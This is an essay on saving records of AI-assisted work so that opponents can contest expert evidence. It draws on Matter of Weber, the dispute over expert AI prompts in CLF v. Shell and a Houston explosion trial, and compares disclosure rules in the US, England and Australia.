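# Provenance Records for Contesting AI-Assisted Reasoning

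## What an opponent needs in order to check a claim made with AI

A provenance record is the saved account of how someone produced a conclusion, from the instructions and inputs to the final text. Laboratory notebooks and accountants' working papers are older examples. When an AI model has done part of the work, the record also has to cover what the person asked, which model answered and what happened to the answer afterwards. Much of this disappears unless somebody saves it. The loss hurts opponents most, because they did not watch the work and have no reason to take the author's word for it. An opponent is anyone with a reason to find fault with the claim, such as the other side in a lawsuit or a critical reviewer.

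The problem came up in a New York trust dispute. Michael Weber died in 2003 and left a trust for his son Owen, with Michael's sister Susan as trustee. The trust came to own a rental property on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which Susan sold for $485,000 in January 2022. Owen objected that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming a 2004 sale that yielded $250,000 and calculating what that money would have become in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, a mutual fund of roughly 60% US stocks and 40% bonds. Ranson used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check his calculations.

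The case came before Jonathan Schopf, a judge of the Surrogate's Court, which handles wills and estates. Schopf (2024) recounts in *Matter of Weber* that Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, say what sources it had relied on, or explain how it arrives at an output. Schopf then used a court computer to ask Copilot what $250,000 placed in the same Vanguard fund would have grown to from December 31, 2004 to January 31, 2021. Copilot returned $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure, though Schopf does not print that figure. The same question on two more court computers returned $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf granted that the differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" put Copilot's reliability in question.

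Schopf had already rejected Ranson's damages figures on ordinary grounds, so the use of Copilot did not decide the case. He denied all of the son's objections, but he also held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI before they offer AI-generated evidence, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing, New York's procedure for deciding whether a method is generally accepted in its field. Rivkin Radler's *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence* notes that the ruling, on its face, applies only to Surrogate's Court practice.

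### How a language model produces an answer

Copilot runs on a large language model, a program that continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, fixed during training, and from the text so far it computes a score for every token that could come next. The program turns those scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and starts again, until the answer is complete. If zᵢ is the score of token i, the probability of drawing that token is

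pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose two digits compete for the next place in a dollar figure, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the program picks the higher-scoring digit about 73% of the time, and at 0.5 about 88%. At zero it always takes the likeliest. Each later digit depends on the earlier ones, so one different draw can alter the rest of the figure. (Chance is only one of several reasons why two runs may differ.)

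The text that the model continues is longer than what the user typed. The user supplies a prompt, which is the text and files given to the model to get an answer. The company behind the product usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Both are part of the context, which is everything the model is given when it answers, including earlier messages, files and search results. The context can therefore differ even when two people type the same prompt.

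They may also reach different models, because the model behind a product name such as "Copilot" can change while the name stays the same. A model snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a reference manual for US judges, warn that with many AI applications the algorithm used today will not be the one used tomorrow. Some systems are AI agents, which can search, open files and run code over many steps. The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes agentic AI as increasingly prevalent. An agent's action log records each step it took, including the tools it called and what they returned.

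Schopf's reasoning looks weak where it relies on Copilot's answers about itself. He asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. The replies recommended checking with experts, which he took as a sign that the developers recognize the need for a trained human supervisor. Copilot generated these replies the same way it generated the dollar figures. They may reflect how Microsoft trained or instructed the system, but they do not measure its accuracy.

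### The parts of the record

An AI's answer depends on the model, its settings, the context and chance. A person then decides what to do with it. A full record has six parts.

| Part | What to save | What Schopf's decision has on it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Every prompt, in order, and the system prompt if the user can get it | Ranson could not recall his prompt |
| Inputs | Files, data and search results in the context | Ranson could not name Copilot's sources |
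| Model and settings | Snapshot, date of use, temperature, and whether tools such as web search were on | The product name |
| Chance | The number of runs and every answer; the starting number for the random draws, if the product offers one | No count of Ranson's runs |
| Intermediate outputs | Drafts, reasoning text (the working a model writes before its answer) and action logs | Nothing |
| Human edits | The differences between what the model returned and what the author signed | A one-page damages report, with no Copilot answer to set beside it |

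The gap in the last row has left even the basic facts of *Weber* uncertain. Schopf wrote that Ranson used Copilot for cross-checking. *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, an account from Bond, Schoeneck & King, the law firm that represented the trustee, has a headline about a damages calculation "Generated by Artificial Intelligence". National Law Review's *Vetting Expert Witnesses For Generative AI Reliance Has Become Essential* also says that Ranson used Copilot to calculate the damages. If Copilot produced the figure, a fault in Copilot undermines it, but if Ranson worked out the figure by other means and only confirmed it with Copilot, the original calculation still stands.

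Courts consider when an expert used AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* describes *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), in which a federal court in New York refused to exclude an expert who had written his report from decades of experience before using a language model to confirm it. An opponent could test such an account with a draft dated before the first prompt.

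### Four kinds of challenge

An opponent can check the result against its sources, rerun the process, change one part to see whether the result still holds, or try to show that someone steered the process. These approaches require quite different amounts of the record.

Checking against sources takes the least. The opponent needs the claim in exact terms, the sources behind it, and enough of the instructions to know what the figure is supposed to represent (which dates, before or after fees). In *Weber* anyone can do it, because the fund's returns are public. Total Real Returns, a website that tabulates fund performance with dividends reinvested, lists a gain of 4.65% for 2005, 11.03% for 2006 and so on. Compounding those yearly figures through 2020 gives

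$250,000 × 1.0465 × 1.1103 × … × 1.1626 ≈ $833,000.

The fund also has a cheaper class of shares for larger accounts. Vanguard's annual report for 2014 shows that $10,000 in that class grew to $19,802 in the ten years from the end of 2004. With the later yearly returns from a fact sheet by Vanguard (2024), $250,000 would have grown to about $849,000 by the end of 2020. Schopf's question covered one more month, but the best month that PortfoliosLab lists for those shares since 2000 was a gain of 8.6%, and the same gain in January would have brought the total to only about $922,000. All three of Copilot's answers were therefore too high for the question as printed. They were within about 0.3% of one another and about 14% above the value of the ordinary shares at the end of 2020.

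If the same compounding continues through December 2021, the total comes to about $950,000, in the middle of Copilot's three answers. Copilot may have continued the calculation eleven months past the date in the question, the published decision may misprint that date, or the match may be a coincidence. A saved copy of the exchange would show whether the date was misprinted, and any search results or working saved with it might show whether Copilot went past the date or the match is a coincidence.

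Checking that arithmetic doesn't require Ranson's prompts. Nor did finding the faults that Schopf identified in the damages report, which started its calculation more than three years before the trust owned the property and left out the $485,000 from the actual sale. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), another case that Greenberg Traurig describes, an expert who had drafted a declaration with a language model cited two academic articles that do not exist. A reader can discover this with only the declaration and a library catalogue. But such checks require something outside the model to compare the claim with. No published table exists for a model's reading of ten thousand emails, or for its judgement that a contract clause is ambiguous, so an opponent has to examine the process that produced those claims.

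A rerun means giving the same model the same context and settings again to see whether the result recurs. It requires the exact instructions and inputs, the model snapshot and the settings. Nobody could rerun Ranson's process because his prompt was gone. Schopf instead repeated his own question on a product that may have changed since Ranson used it. It is not clear why his three answers differed, though chance, different search results or different settings on the three computers could explain it. He probably gave the spread too much weight, since a difference of about $3,000 in an estimate of $950,000 would rarely matter to a damages award. An overstatement of around $100,000 would matter, and if the printed date is right, all three answers contained one, so asking again would only have made the wrong figure look more reliable.

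An opponent can usually learn more by changing one element, holding the others fixed and seeing what happens to the conclusion, but this requires more from the record than a rerun does. The opponent needs everything required for a rerun, in a form that can be edited and run, and several runs of each version, because a change in the result means little unless it exceeds the differences produced by chance. In *Weber*, the obvious element to vary is the start date. If the imaginary investment begins at the end of 2007, shortly before the January 2008 date from which Schopf treated the property as the trust's, the total at the end of 2020 drops from about $833,000 to about $675,000. An opponent could also change the fund, since Schopf thought the funds that actually held the trust's money would have made a fairer comparison. Both tests vary the calculation and can be done by hand. To learn what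 Copilot contributed, the opponent would put January 2021 and then December 2021 into the same prompt. If the answers were about the same, the end date had little or no effect.

Steering is the hardest to show, because most of the evidence is in material that never reaches the final text. Suppose an expert asks for a damages figure nine times, with slightly different wording each time, and reports the ninth answer. That figure may be defensible against the sources, and rerunning the ninth prompt may produce it again. Only the other eight attempts would show that the expert had selected an answer. The opponent therefore needs every prompt and answer in order, including the abandoned ones, along with the system prompt, the drafts, the edits, and the files that the author considered and left out. Nothing in Schopf's decision suggests that Ranson did anything of the kind, but the trustee's lawyers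 had no means of ruling it out. National Law Review's list of questions for an opposing expert includes which app the expert used, when, how many times and with what prompts. The number of times is the detail that bears on selection, but memory is an unreliable source for it, and the opponent is equally unable to check whether the expert has honestly forgotten or is hiding something.

### Records for auditors and records for opponents

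Suppose Ranson had saved one prompt, one answer and a note that the answer agreed with his own figure. A friendly auditor, someone whose job is to confirm that the work followed a sound procedure, might well have passed the file, because the documents would be genuine and cross-checking a calculation is good practice. The trustee's lawyers would have wanted to know whether an earlier answer had disagreed, and they couldn't have learned that from a file whose contents Ranson had chosen.

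An opponent has to be able to find what the author would rather omit, and so needs more than the summary that an auditor who trusts the author could start from. Software should capture the record as the work happens, because a record the author reconstructs later will contain what they remember and want to include. The record should hold the original text of each exchange, with something like consecutive numbering so that a missing session leaves a visible gap. The opponent must be free to search all of it, not just excerpts the author chose.

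In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on his blog, Eric Goldman argues that an expert's use of AI needs no special treatment. An expert who calculates investment returns in a spreadsheet would probably have to hand over the file so that opponents could examine its assumptions and arithmetic, and Goldman regards chatbot queries as another case of showing one's work. He seems right about the duty to disclose, but a chat transcript is much less useful to an opponent than a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet includes its formulas, so an opponent can change the start date and see how the total changes. A transcript may contain nothing between the question and the answer, and an opponent who wants to try another start date needs access to the same snapshot of the model.

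Authors also have a reason to keep the fuller record. National Law Review cautions lawyers that questions about AI use can backfire, because an expert's analysis looks stronger if they turn up no weak spots. Baker and Hobart, writing about judicial decisions involving an algorithm, want documentation good enough for review and appeal. This amounts to an opponent's standard, since the losing side is normally the one that appeals. Schopf's rule requires less. Counsel must disclose the use of AI, and the court decides how far the hearing should go, but he did not list prompts, model versions or earlier attempts among what the other side must receive.

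## What courts make experts disclose about their instructions

Long before experts used chatbots, courts had to decide how much of an expert's preparation the other side may see. A lawyer who hires an expert chooses the questions, sends the documents and may tell the expert what to assume, and those choices can determine the expert's answer. The US federal courts, the courts of England and Wales, and the Federal Court of Australia have rules on this that differ considerably.

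Take a lawsuit over a business that the defendant allegedly ruined. The claimant's expert values it with a standard formula for a business whose profits grow at a steady rate forever:

V = C / (r − g)

Here C is next year's profit, r is the yearly return a buyer would demand and g is the growth rate. With a profit of $1 million and a required return of 8%, growth of 3% makes the business worth $20 million, and growth of 1% makes it worth about $14.3 million. The expert's first draft uses 1%. The claimant's lawyer then tells her by email to assume 3%. He or she adds that at 1% the claim would be worth less than the $16 million settlement offer the claimant has refused, and attaches an industry forecast of 1% growth. The expert changes the rate, and her final report contains no arithmetical mistake.

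### The United States: from full disclosure to protected drafts

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 governs discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand information from the other. Since 1993 it has required most hired experts to write a detailed report. The 1993 version called for the "data or other information" the expert had considered. According to an official note, litigants should no longer be able to claim privilege for material they gave their experts, even if the experts did not rely on it. The Civil Rules Advisory Committee (2009), which drafts changes to the rule, reported that this note had led to a widespread practice of allowing discovery of all drafts and all communications between lawyers and experts. Under that practice, the opponent in the example would get the email, the forecast and the first draft.

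According to the committee, a few practising lawyers and many academics argued for such disclosure on the grounds that a judge or jury needs to know how far an expert has shaped an opinion to suit the lawyer. A former litigator turned legal academic, who mostly researched the cross-examination of experts, opposed the new protections in a letter headed *Proposed amendments to Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. The argument's appeal is clear in the growth-rate example, where about $5.7 million of the valuation depends on a number that the lawyer picked for its effect, and the only record of that reason is the email.

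But most lawyers tried to avoid leaving such an email behind. A report to the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, described lawyers who hired two sets of experts, one to do the work and develop the opinions and the other to testify. Lawyers also worked hard to keep testifying experts from taking notes or writing drafts, so that the final report was the only record. The Civil Rules Advisory Committee added that experts might use software to scrub old drafts from their computers, and observed that "[d]raft reports somehow do not exist." Some good experts refused to work under these conditions, and hiring a second set of experts gave an advantage to whichever side could afford it.

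Opposing lawyers then spent hours of depositions (sworn questioning before trial) looking for material that nobody had created. Many instead agreed at the start of a case not to ask for each other's drafts. New Jersey already protected drafts in its state courts, and lawyers there for both plaintiffs and defendants told the committee that discovery had improved without reducing the quality of information about experts' opinions. The report to the Judicial Conference concluded that practitioners' experience did not support the academics' worry about hidden influence. It said the best way to expose a bad opinion is to cross-examine the expert on its substance and present evidence against it.

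Lawyers on both sides told the committees about the same evasions, which were wasting their time and money, and there is little reason to doubt them. Their failure to find hidden influence is much weaker evidence that it was rare, because they were searching files that other lawyers had taken care to keep empty. The New Jersey lawyers' evidence was limited in a similar way, since they never saw the other side's drafts and could not know what was in them.

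The amended rule appears in the US Supreme Court's *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2010) and took effect on December 1, 2010. An expert's report must now give the "facts or data" the expert considered, without the words "or other information". The rule protects drafts in whatever form someone recorded them. It also protects communications between a party's lawyer and an expert who has to write a report, except to the extent that they

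- relate to the expert's pay,
- identify facts or data that the lawyer provided and the expert considered, or
- identify assumptions that the lawyer provided and the expert relied on.

Under this wording, the opponent can seek discovery of any fact from the lawyer that the expert considered, even if she then set it aside, but of an assumption only if she relied on it. If the lawyer had first proposed 4% and the expert had rejected it, the opponent would probably not be entitled to the message proposing it.

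In the example, the opponent can learn that the lawyer supplied the 3%, and also gets the forecast. The sentence about the settlement offer stays hidden because the exception covers only the part of the email that identifies the assumption. The first draft also stays hidden. The opponent can still ask the expert under oath whether she considered another rate. According to the report to the Judicial Conference, parties remain free to explore what an expert "considered, adopted, rejected, or failed to consider". The opponent might therefore learn about the 1%, but would be relying on the expert's memory and candour.

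Despite the new protection for drafts, a party can still obtain protected material by showing that it has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship, although the court must then shield the lawyer's own thinking. The Federal Bar Association (2011) therefore slightly overstated the protection when it described it as a bright-line rule against discovery. The amendment also left a large gap in disclosure, because opponents can ordinarily learn nothing from an expert whom a party hired only to help it prepare and does not plan to call as a witness.

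### England: a summary that the court normally trusts

English courts require the expert to summarise the instructions, but limit how far the opponent can check that summary. Rule 35.10(3) of the Civil Procedure Rules (Ministry of Justice, *Part 35*) requires a report to state the substance of all material instructions, written or oral, on which the expert based it. Rule 35.10(4) removes legal privilege from those instructions. But the court will not order a party to disclose a particular document, or let the opponent question the expert about the instructions, unless it has reasonable grounds to consider the summary inaccurate or incomplete.

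The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) counts everything that solicitors send to an expert as "instructions", and the report should list it all with dates. Experts may not leave out "off-the-record" oral instructions. They must separate the facts they know from the facts they assume, and where the parties dispute a material fact, they should give an opinion on each version. If the parties in the example dispute the growth rate, the expert should report both $20 million and $14.3 million. The opponent could then see how the assumption changes the result without seeing the email.

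In *Lucas v Barking, Havering & Redbridge Hospitals NHS Trust* (2003), a personal injury claimant served two expert reports. Both referred to his witness statement, and one also referred to an earlier expert report. The hospital trust asked to inspect these documents under a separate rule on documents mentioned in a party's papers, and a junior judge agreed. According to Casemine's *Lucas v. Barking, Havering & Redbridge Hospitals NHS Trust*, the Court of Appeal reversed the order, holding that "instructions" covers the material a lawyer supplies as well as the task the lawyer sets. The restriction therefore applied to the witness statement and the earlier report, and the trust could not see them because nothing suggested that the experts had summarised them badly.

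The broad definition widens what the expert has to summarise, but it also puts more documents out of the opponent's reach. If the expert sets out the parts of a privileged document that were material to the instructions, the rest stays privileged, as the construction magazine Building explained in its note on the case. The expert decides which parts were material. She has a reason to be careful, because a false statement in the report can lead to proceedings for contempt of court, but an honest expert can still misjudge what an opponent would find useful.

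The opponent also has to find grounds for doubting a summary without seeing the instructions it summarises. Sometimes the report itself provides them. In *Instructing Experts* (2018), the barrister Chris Gutteridge describes a clinical negligence trial in which he persuaded the judge to order disclosure of the defendant's letter of instruction and to let him question the expert about it. The letter and the answers, he writes, "changed the complexion of the trial completely". He calls this an extreme example and thinks most such letters are bland, but he says some reports begin with little more than thanks for the solicitor's letter, which in his view could never satisfy the rule.

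Other omissions come to light by chance. A judgment published by The National Archives concerns a dispute over metal castings. The claimant's solicitors discovered that the defendant's solicitors had been in contact with an expert between his first and second reports. They asked for the correspondence but never received it. A lower court let the claimant rely on a different expert, which limited the damage but did not reveal what anyone had told the first expert.

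An opponent can send the expert written questions about the report. Part 35 allows this once, within 28 days of receiving the report and only for clarification, unless the court or the other side permits more. "Where did the 3% come from?" would seem to qualify if the report does not make the source clear. If the expert does not answer, the court can bar the party that instructed her from relying on her evidence.

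### Australia: attach the documents

The Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016) more directly requires an expert to attach copies of the documents that record "any instructions", along with any material the lawyer told the expert to consider. The lawyer's email would go to the opponent with the report and, as the practice note is written, so would its sentence about the settlement offer. Lawyers who know this will word their emails more carefully.

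The practice note also says that an opinion may have little or no value unless the expert states its assumptions and reasoning. The other side must receive any calculations the report refers to at the same time as the report. The court discourages the American practice of hiring a second, consulting expert to keep the testifying expert uncontaminated.

Lawyers can avoid a disclosure rule that covers only documents by instructing the expert orally. Mondaq's *To write or not to write* discusses a case in which Justice Lee found that the expert's "true instruction" had been oral and came out only when the expert gave evidence at trial. The expert's report must still identify the questions and assumptions, but if nobody wrote the conversation down, there is nothing to attach. England's rule is stronger in principle because it expressly covers oral instructions, although the opponent still depends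 on the expert to report them.

The table applies the three systems to the example.

| Item | US federal courts | England and Wales | Federal Court of Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's instruction to assume 3% | Open to discovery, because the expert relied on it | Summary in the report | Copy of the email with the report |
| The lawyer's reason, in the same email | Normally hidden | Normally hidden, unless the court doubts the summary | In the attached email |
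| The 1% forecast | In the report, if the expert considered it | On the list of material sent | Copy with the report, if the lawyer told the expert to consider it |
| The first draft, at 1% | Normally hidden, though the opponent can ask what rates the expert considered | Not among the required contents of the report | Not among the required attachments, though the court can order an exchange of drafts |

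All three give the opponent the 3%. With that and the formula, anyone can put in another rate and see how the value changes. The opponent can show that 1% is more realistic without knowing why the lawyer chose 3%, which supports the American committees' view that attacking the substance works better than looking for the lawyer's influence. But this depends on having a formula. An opinion drawn from reading a company's emails has no single number to change, so the way the lawyer framed the question would matter much more.

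### What a prompt resembles

These rules mostly govern what passes from a lawyer to an expert. When an expert types a question into a chatbot, she is giving the instructions. In everyday language a prompt is plainly an instruction, but rule 35.10 is about the instructions an expert receives. Nor does the American protection for communications seem to apply, since it covers a lawyer talking to a witness and a chatbot is neither. The legal category fits best if the lawyer writes the prompt and sends it to the expert to run. The Australian practice note would then require a copy, and the English guidance would require the expert to list it. An American opponent could get at the facts and assumptions in it but probably not the rest. (Lawyers may also claim protection for prompts they run themselves, as part of their own preparation for the case.)

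A prompt can also contain an assumption, such as an instruction to use 3% growth. The expert has to disclose that assumption as part of the basis for her opinion, whether she typed it into a chatbot or a spreadsheet. But once she has disclosed the 3%, she has arguably done her duty, and the opponent never sees the surrounding words. Their absence matters little when a formula turns the rate into a value, but it matters more when a language model does, because those words also affect the model's output.

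Some prompts are closer to private notes, such as when an expert asks a model which issues to look into and then ignores most of the reply. The law firm Milbank describes *Dongguk University v. Yale University*, in which a US court ordered a party to produce its expert's notes because they were neither drafts of a report nor communications with the lawyer. Several courts took this strict view after 2010. Others have since read the protection for drafts more broadly, and the line between a note and a draft remains unclear.

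If the expert pastes a paragraph into an AI chat and asks for a firmer version, the exchange looks like a draft. The American rule protects drafts however they are recorded, so she has a reasonable argument for withholding both the old paragraph and the new one. But chats tend to end in text that goes into the report, and a court that treated every such chat as a draft would hide the abandoned attempts, which contain most of the evidence of steering.

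Prompts can also be seen as part of an expert's method, since a prompt that sorts documents or calculates a loss serves the same purpose as a laboratory procedure or a spreadsheet formula. English guidance already requires experts to state the methodology of any scientific or technical test, and the Australian practice note requires them to hand over analyses the report refers to. Canada's Federal Court considers that an expert's summary of methodology should disclose the use of AI, according to Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Artificial Intelligence in Practice*. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a US magistrate judge treated an expert's prompts as part of her method and ordered her side to produce them, though the order was on hold in June.

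A prompt seems best described as part of the expert's method if its answer affected the expert's conclusion. Ranson's question to Copilot in *Weber* would qualify, since he used it to test his figures. This description also gives the opponent the most information, because disclosing a method means disclosing enough detail for somebody else to assess it. Each exchange should be classified by what it was used for, since an expert might use a single chat to explore the issues, calculate a value and polish a paragraph. The expert's own side will normally be the first to decide which parts of the chat the opponent may see and which the expert may withhold.

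The evasions used after 1993 would be easy to repeat with prompts. A consulting expert could try twenty versions of a prompt and pass the best one to the testifying expert, who would run it once and disclose it in full. An expert working alone could delete the chats that went badly. Rule 26 sets out what an expert's report must contain, but it does not require the expert to take notes or keep drafts. A court that orders production of prompts will get only the ones that still exist.

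## Court orders and rules on experts' AI prompts

In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an environmental group to disclose the prompts that its expert's team had given to an AI model, though the prompts may no longer exist. The order appears to be the first US federal decision of its kind. In a lawsuit in Houston, lawyers obtained about 350 pages of an expert's conversations with ChatGPT during a three-hour pause in his deposition. Some Australian courts now have written rules on experts' use of AI, and an advisory body in England has proposed one. Based on the two cases, a practical test of these rules is whether they give an opponent a log or only a statement that the expert used AI, because an opponent can do far more with a log.

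### The missing log in Connecticut

The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF) sued Shell and other companies in 2021, alleging that they had failed to prepare a petroleum storage terminal in New Haven for storms and rising seas. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, to give an opinion on what Shell knew about such risks and when. Much of the evidence was in a large collection of documents that the defendants had handed over. Oreskes and her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used AI to select a smaller set for her to work from.

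According to ACEDS's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), an account by the lawyer Kelly Twigger, they used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They reached the models through an API, a connection that lets a user's own program send text to a model and receive the reply. Such a program saves only what its author tells it to save. (The ordinary ChatGPT website, by contrast, normally keeps a user's past conversations until the user deletes them.)

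According to Mayer Brown, Oreskes's report of May 8, 2025 disclosed the use of AI and listed certain search terms and their frequencies. When Shell's lawyers questioned her under oath that September, she said that the AI had searched the documents by keyword, that she had then read every document it found, and that it had generated nothing in her report.

CLF's account of what it had kept changed. In August 2025 it said that "no experimental prompts were stored". In December Kaurov declared that he "did not export or preserve a complete native prompt/output log", which does not rule out a partial one. By June 2026 CLF maintained that no log existed in any form.

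On December 23, 2025, Shell and its co-defendants asked the court for the AI material or, failing that, for sanctions over evidence that CLF had not preserved, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co*. Shell argued that without the prompts it could not properly cross-examine Oreskes, because it could not tell how the AI had affected her opinions or whether the model had made things up. *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* (Clark, 2026) reports CLF's reply that the prompts had served only to "cull a large document universe" and that Oreskes had never considered them in forming her opinions.

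In April 2026 a judge told the lawyers that they "must actually speak for four hours", not counting time spent writing emails, before coming back to court (Atkins, 2026, *Shell, Enviro Group Ordered To 'Actually Speak For 4 Hours'*). The talks settled a separate dispute over whether the team had breached confidentiality by putting Shell's documents on Azure, but not the dispute over the prompts and outputs.

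On May 18, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected three arguments from CLF in a short docket entry. Most of the order appears in Reason's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery*.

CLF first argued that an expert's prompts fall outside the scope of discovery under Rule 26. Farrish held that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery" and that Oreskes's methodology included the way she narrowed the documents. This seems right even if the AI wrote none of the report. By reading everything the model selected, Oreskes could catch irrelevant documents but not relevant ones that the model had left out. Either error could affect an opinion about what a company knew. The principle also predates this case. As ACEDS points out, US courts have for years allowed discovery of the search terms and sampling rules that lawyers use to sift large collections of documents.

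The parties had also agreed not to seek each other's "expert notes, drafts, or communications" from the drafting of reports, and CLF argued that prompts were notes. Farrish replied that such an agreement "must be quite clear" before he would use it to block relevant discovery, and that this one was not. He did not hold that prompts can never be notes. Parties that both prefer secrecy could therefore write "AI prompts and outputs" into their agreement, which might well shield the whole record from discovery.

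Finally, CLF said it had nothing left to produce, because Oreskes had used "search terms", not prompts, and it had already handed over the terms. A court normally accepts a party's word that something does not exist, but Farrish declined to do so because Kaurov's declaration had used the word "prompt[s]", which gave Shell evidence for its doubts.

The difference between a search term and a prompt matters a good deal to an opponent. One prompt might tell the model to list every document that mentions sea level, and another to list every document showing that managers knew sea level rise threatened their terminals. Both contain the search term "sea level", but the second requires the model to judge what managers knew, which is close to the question CLF hired Oreskes to answer. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) makes the related point that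 prompts can expose a mismatch between what an expert told the AI to do and what she later claims the documents show.

According to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026), Kaurov declared that the team had used prompts and model outputs interactively to identify potentially relevant documents. That sounds like a series of instructions, each adjusted in response to the last answer. CLF's description would be fairer if the model did little more than suggest keywords and an ordinary program counted them. The list of terms in Oreskes's report is not enough to establish which process the team used.

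Farrish made no finding that any prompts survived. He ordered CLF to revise its answers to any formal requests that called for prompts or queries. If a diligent search turned up nothing more, CLF had to say so in a signed response, and it would risk sanctions if that statement later proved untrue.

### The objection and the stay

CLF objected on June 1, the day the revised answers were due, and asked District Judge Vernon Oliver to suspend the order while he considered the objection. Oliver suspended it on June 3. Shell opposed the delay in a brief, arguing that AI "is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", as eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay* (2026) reports. The order was still on hold in July, when Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* described the case as a developing issue.

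Oliver can overturn a magistrate judge's discovery order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. CLF's best argument is that Shell never served a formal request for the prompts, only emails and letters, and that a court cannot compel answers to informal requests. CLF adds that the proper ways to get information from an expert are a deposition or a subpoena. If Oliver agrees, he can overturn the order without deciding whether opponents are entitled to an expert's prompts, and Shell might then be able to start again with a formal request.

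CLF also says Farrish should have applied the part of Rule 26 that lists what an expert's report must contain, including the "facts or data" the expert considered, rather than the broad definition of what is open to discovery. This argument looks weaker, because the committees that narrowed the rule in 2010 still expected opponents to explore what an expert had failed to consider, and Oreskes had no chance to consider a document that the model screened out.

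The objection to Farrish's precedent is stronger. He relied on a single case, *Macchia v. ADP*, which CLF says concerned the discovery of facts, not of experts' work. Mayer Brown also calls the legal basis for the order thin. CLF also argues that the agreement on notes and drafts did cover this kind of research material, and that Shell's motion came too late and overlaps with a pending motion to exclude Oreskes's testimony altogether.

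Even if Oliver upholds the order, Shell might receive the instructions without the lists of documents that the model returned, because the order covers prompts and queries but does not require CLF to produce every output. Farrish did not rule on prompts written by lawyers, on legal privilege or on whether Oreskes may testify. He imposed no sanctions for the missing log.

It is also unclear how far CLF must search for the prompts. ACEDS argues that CLF must ask Microsoft, since Kaurov was Microsoft's customer and Azure may keep prompts for a time to check for abuse. Any temporary copy of work done before May 2025 has probably been deleted by now, but CLF could confirm that. If nobody has a copy, the dispute would be about whether CLF took reasonable steps to preserve evidence that it should have known would matter. A court can penalise a party for failing to do so, but Shell would still not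 know what the model had been asked to look for.

The documents are Shell's own, an advantage few opponents have, so it can search them for anything that contradicts Oreskes and ask her why her report leaves it out. But without the log, she may be unable to say whether the model missed the document, the instructions excluded it, or she read it and thought it unimportant, and each answer would point to a different fault.

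### The surviving log in Houston

In January 2020, leaking gas exploded at Watson Grinding, a manufacturing plant in Houston, killing three people and destroying roughly 200 homes. 404 Media's *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’* reports that federal investigators traced the leak to a degraded and poorly crimped hose. Dozens of homeowners sued, alleging, among other things, that 3M had not properly serviced the plant's gas detection system.

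Autenrieth, one of 3M's experts, had used ChatGPT to prepare his report. His use of it came under scrutiny at his deposition, which the lawyers paused for three hours while his logs were gathered, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). The logs ran to about 350 pages. In one prompt, Autenrieth asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault" for the blast. In another, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

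3M then tried to disqualify Autenrieth, a witness it had hired. The plaintiffs took the unusual step of calling him to the stand and had him explain how he had used AI in the report.

The log supports several lines of questioning that the report alone would not. The first prompt quoted above is direct evidence of steering because it specifies the conclusion before the model had written anything. The question about the pictures bears on whether Autenrieth knew the equipment he was writing about, though he may have had a good reason to ask it, and the rest of that exchange would help show whether he had one. The log can also help establish who wrote what. Plagiarism Today describes the report as almost entirely AI-generated, while 404 Media says that ChatGPT wrote significant portions. Anyone with both documents can compare ChatGPT's replies with the report to measure the overlap.

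A more charitable reading of the "0% at fault" prompt is that Autenrieth had already studied the evidence, decided that the company was blameless, and wanted help writing that up. Dated notes from before the first prompt would support this reading. Without them, an opponent could change only "0%" to "50%" and run the prompt several times. If ChatGPT produced equally confident arguments for shared blame, its text would add nothing to whatever reasons Autenrieth already had.

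The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded the plaintiffs $61.5 million. Nothing made public shows what the jurors thought of the ChatGPT evidence, and the verdict alone does not show that the log affected the outcome, because other juries hearing claims over the same explosion have reached widely different verdicts. *Jury awarded $118 million in damages to 7 victims* (Jones, 2025) reported a verdict from November 2025, and a press release from the winning lawyers, carried by EZ Newswire, put 3M's share of the fault in that trial at 49%. *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reported that another jury blamed Watson Grinding alone in May 2026. The 30% finding falls between those two results. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

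The May 2026 verdict also shows the limits of evidence of steering. The jury reached the conclusion that Autenrieth had told ChatGPT to defend. His prompt is good reason to put little weight on his report, but it is not evidence of whether 3M was at fault.

### What the written rules require

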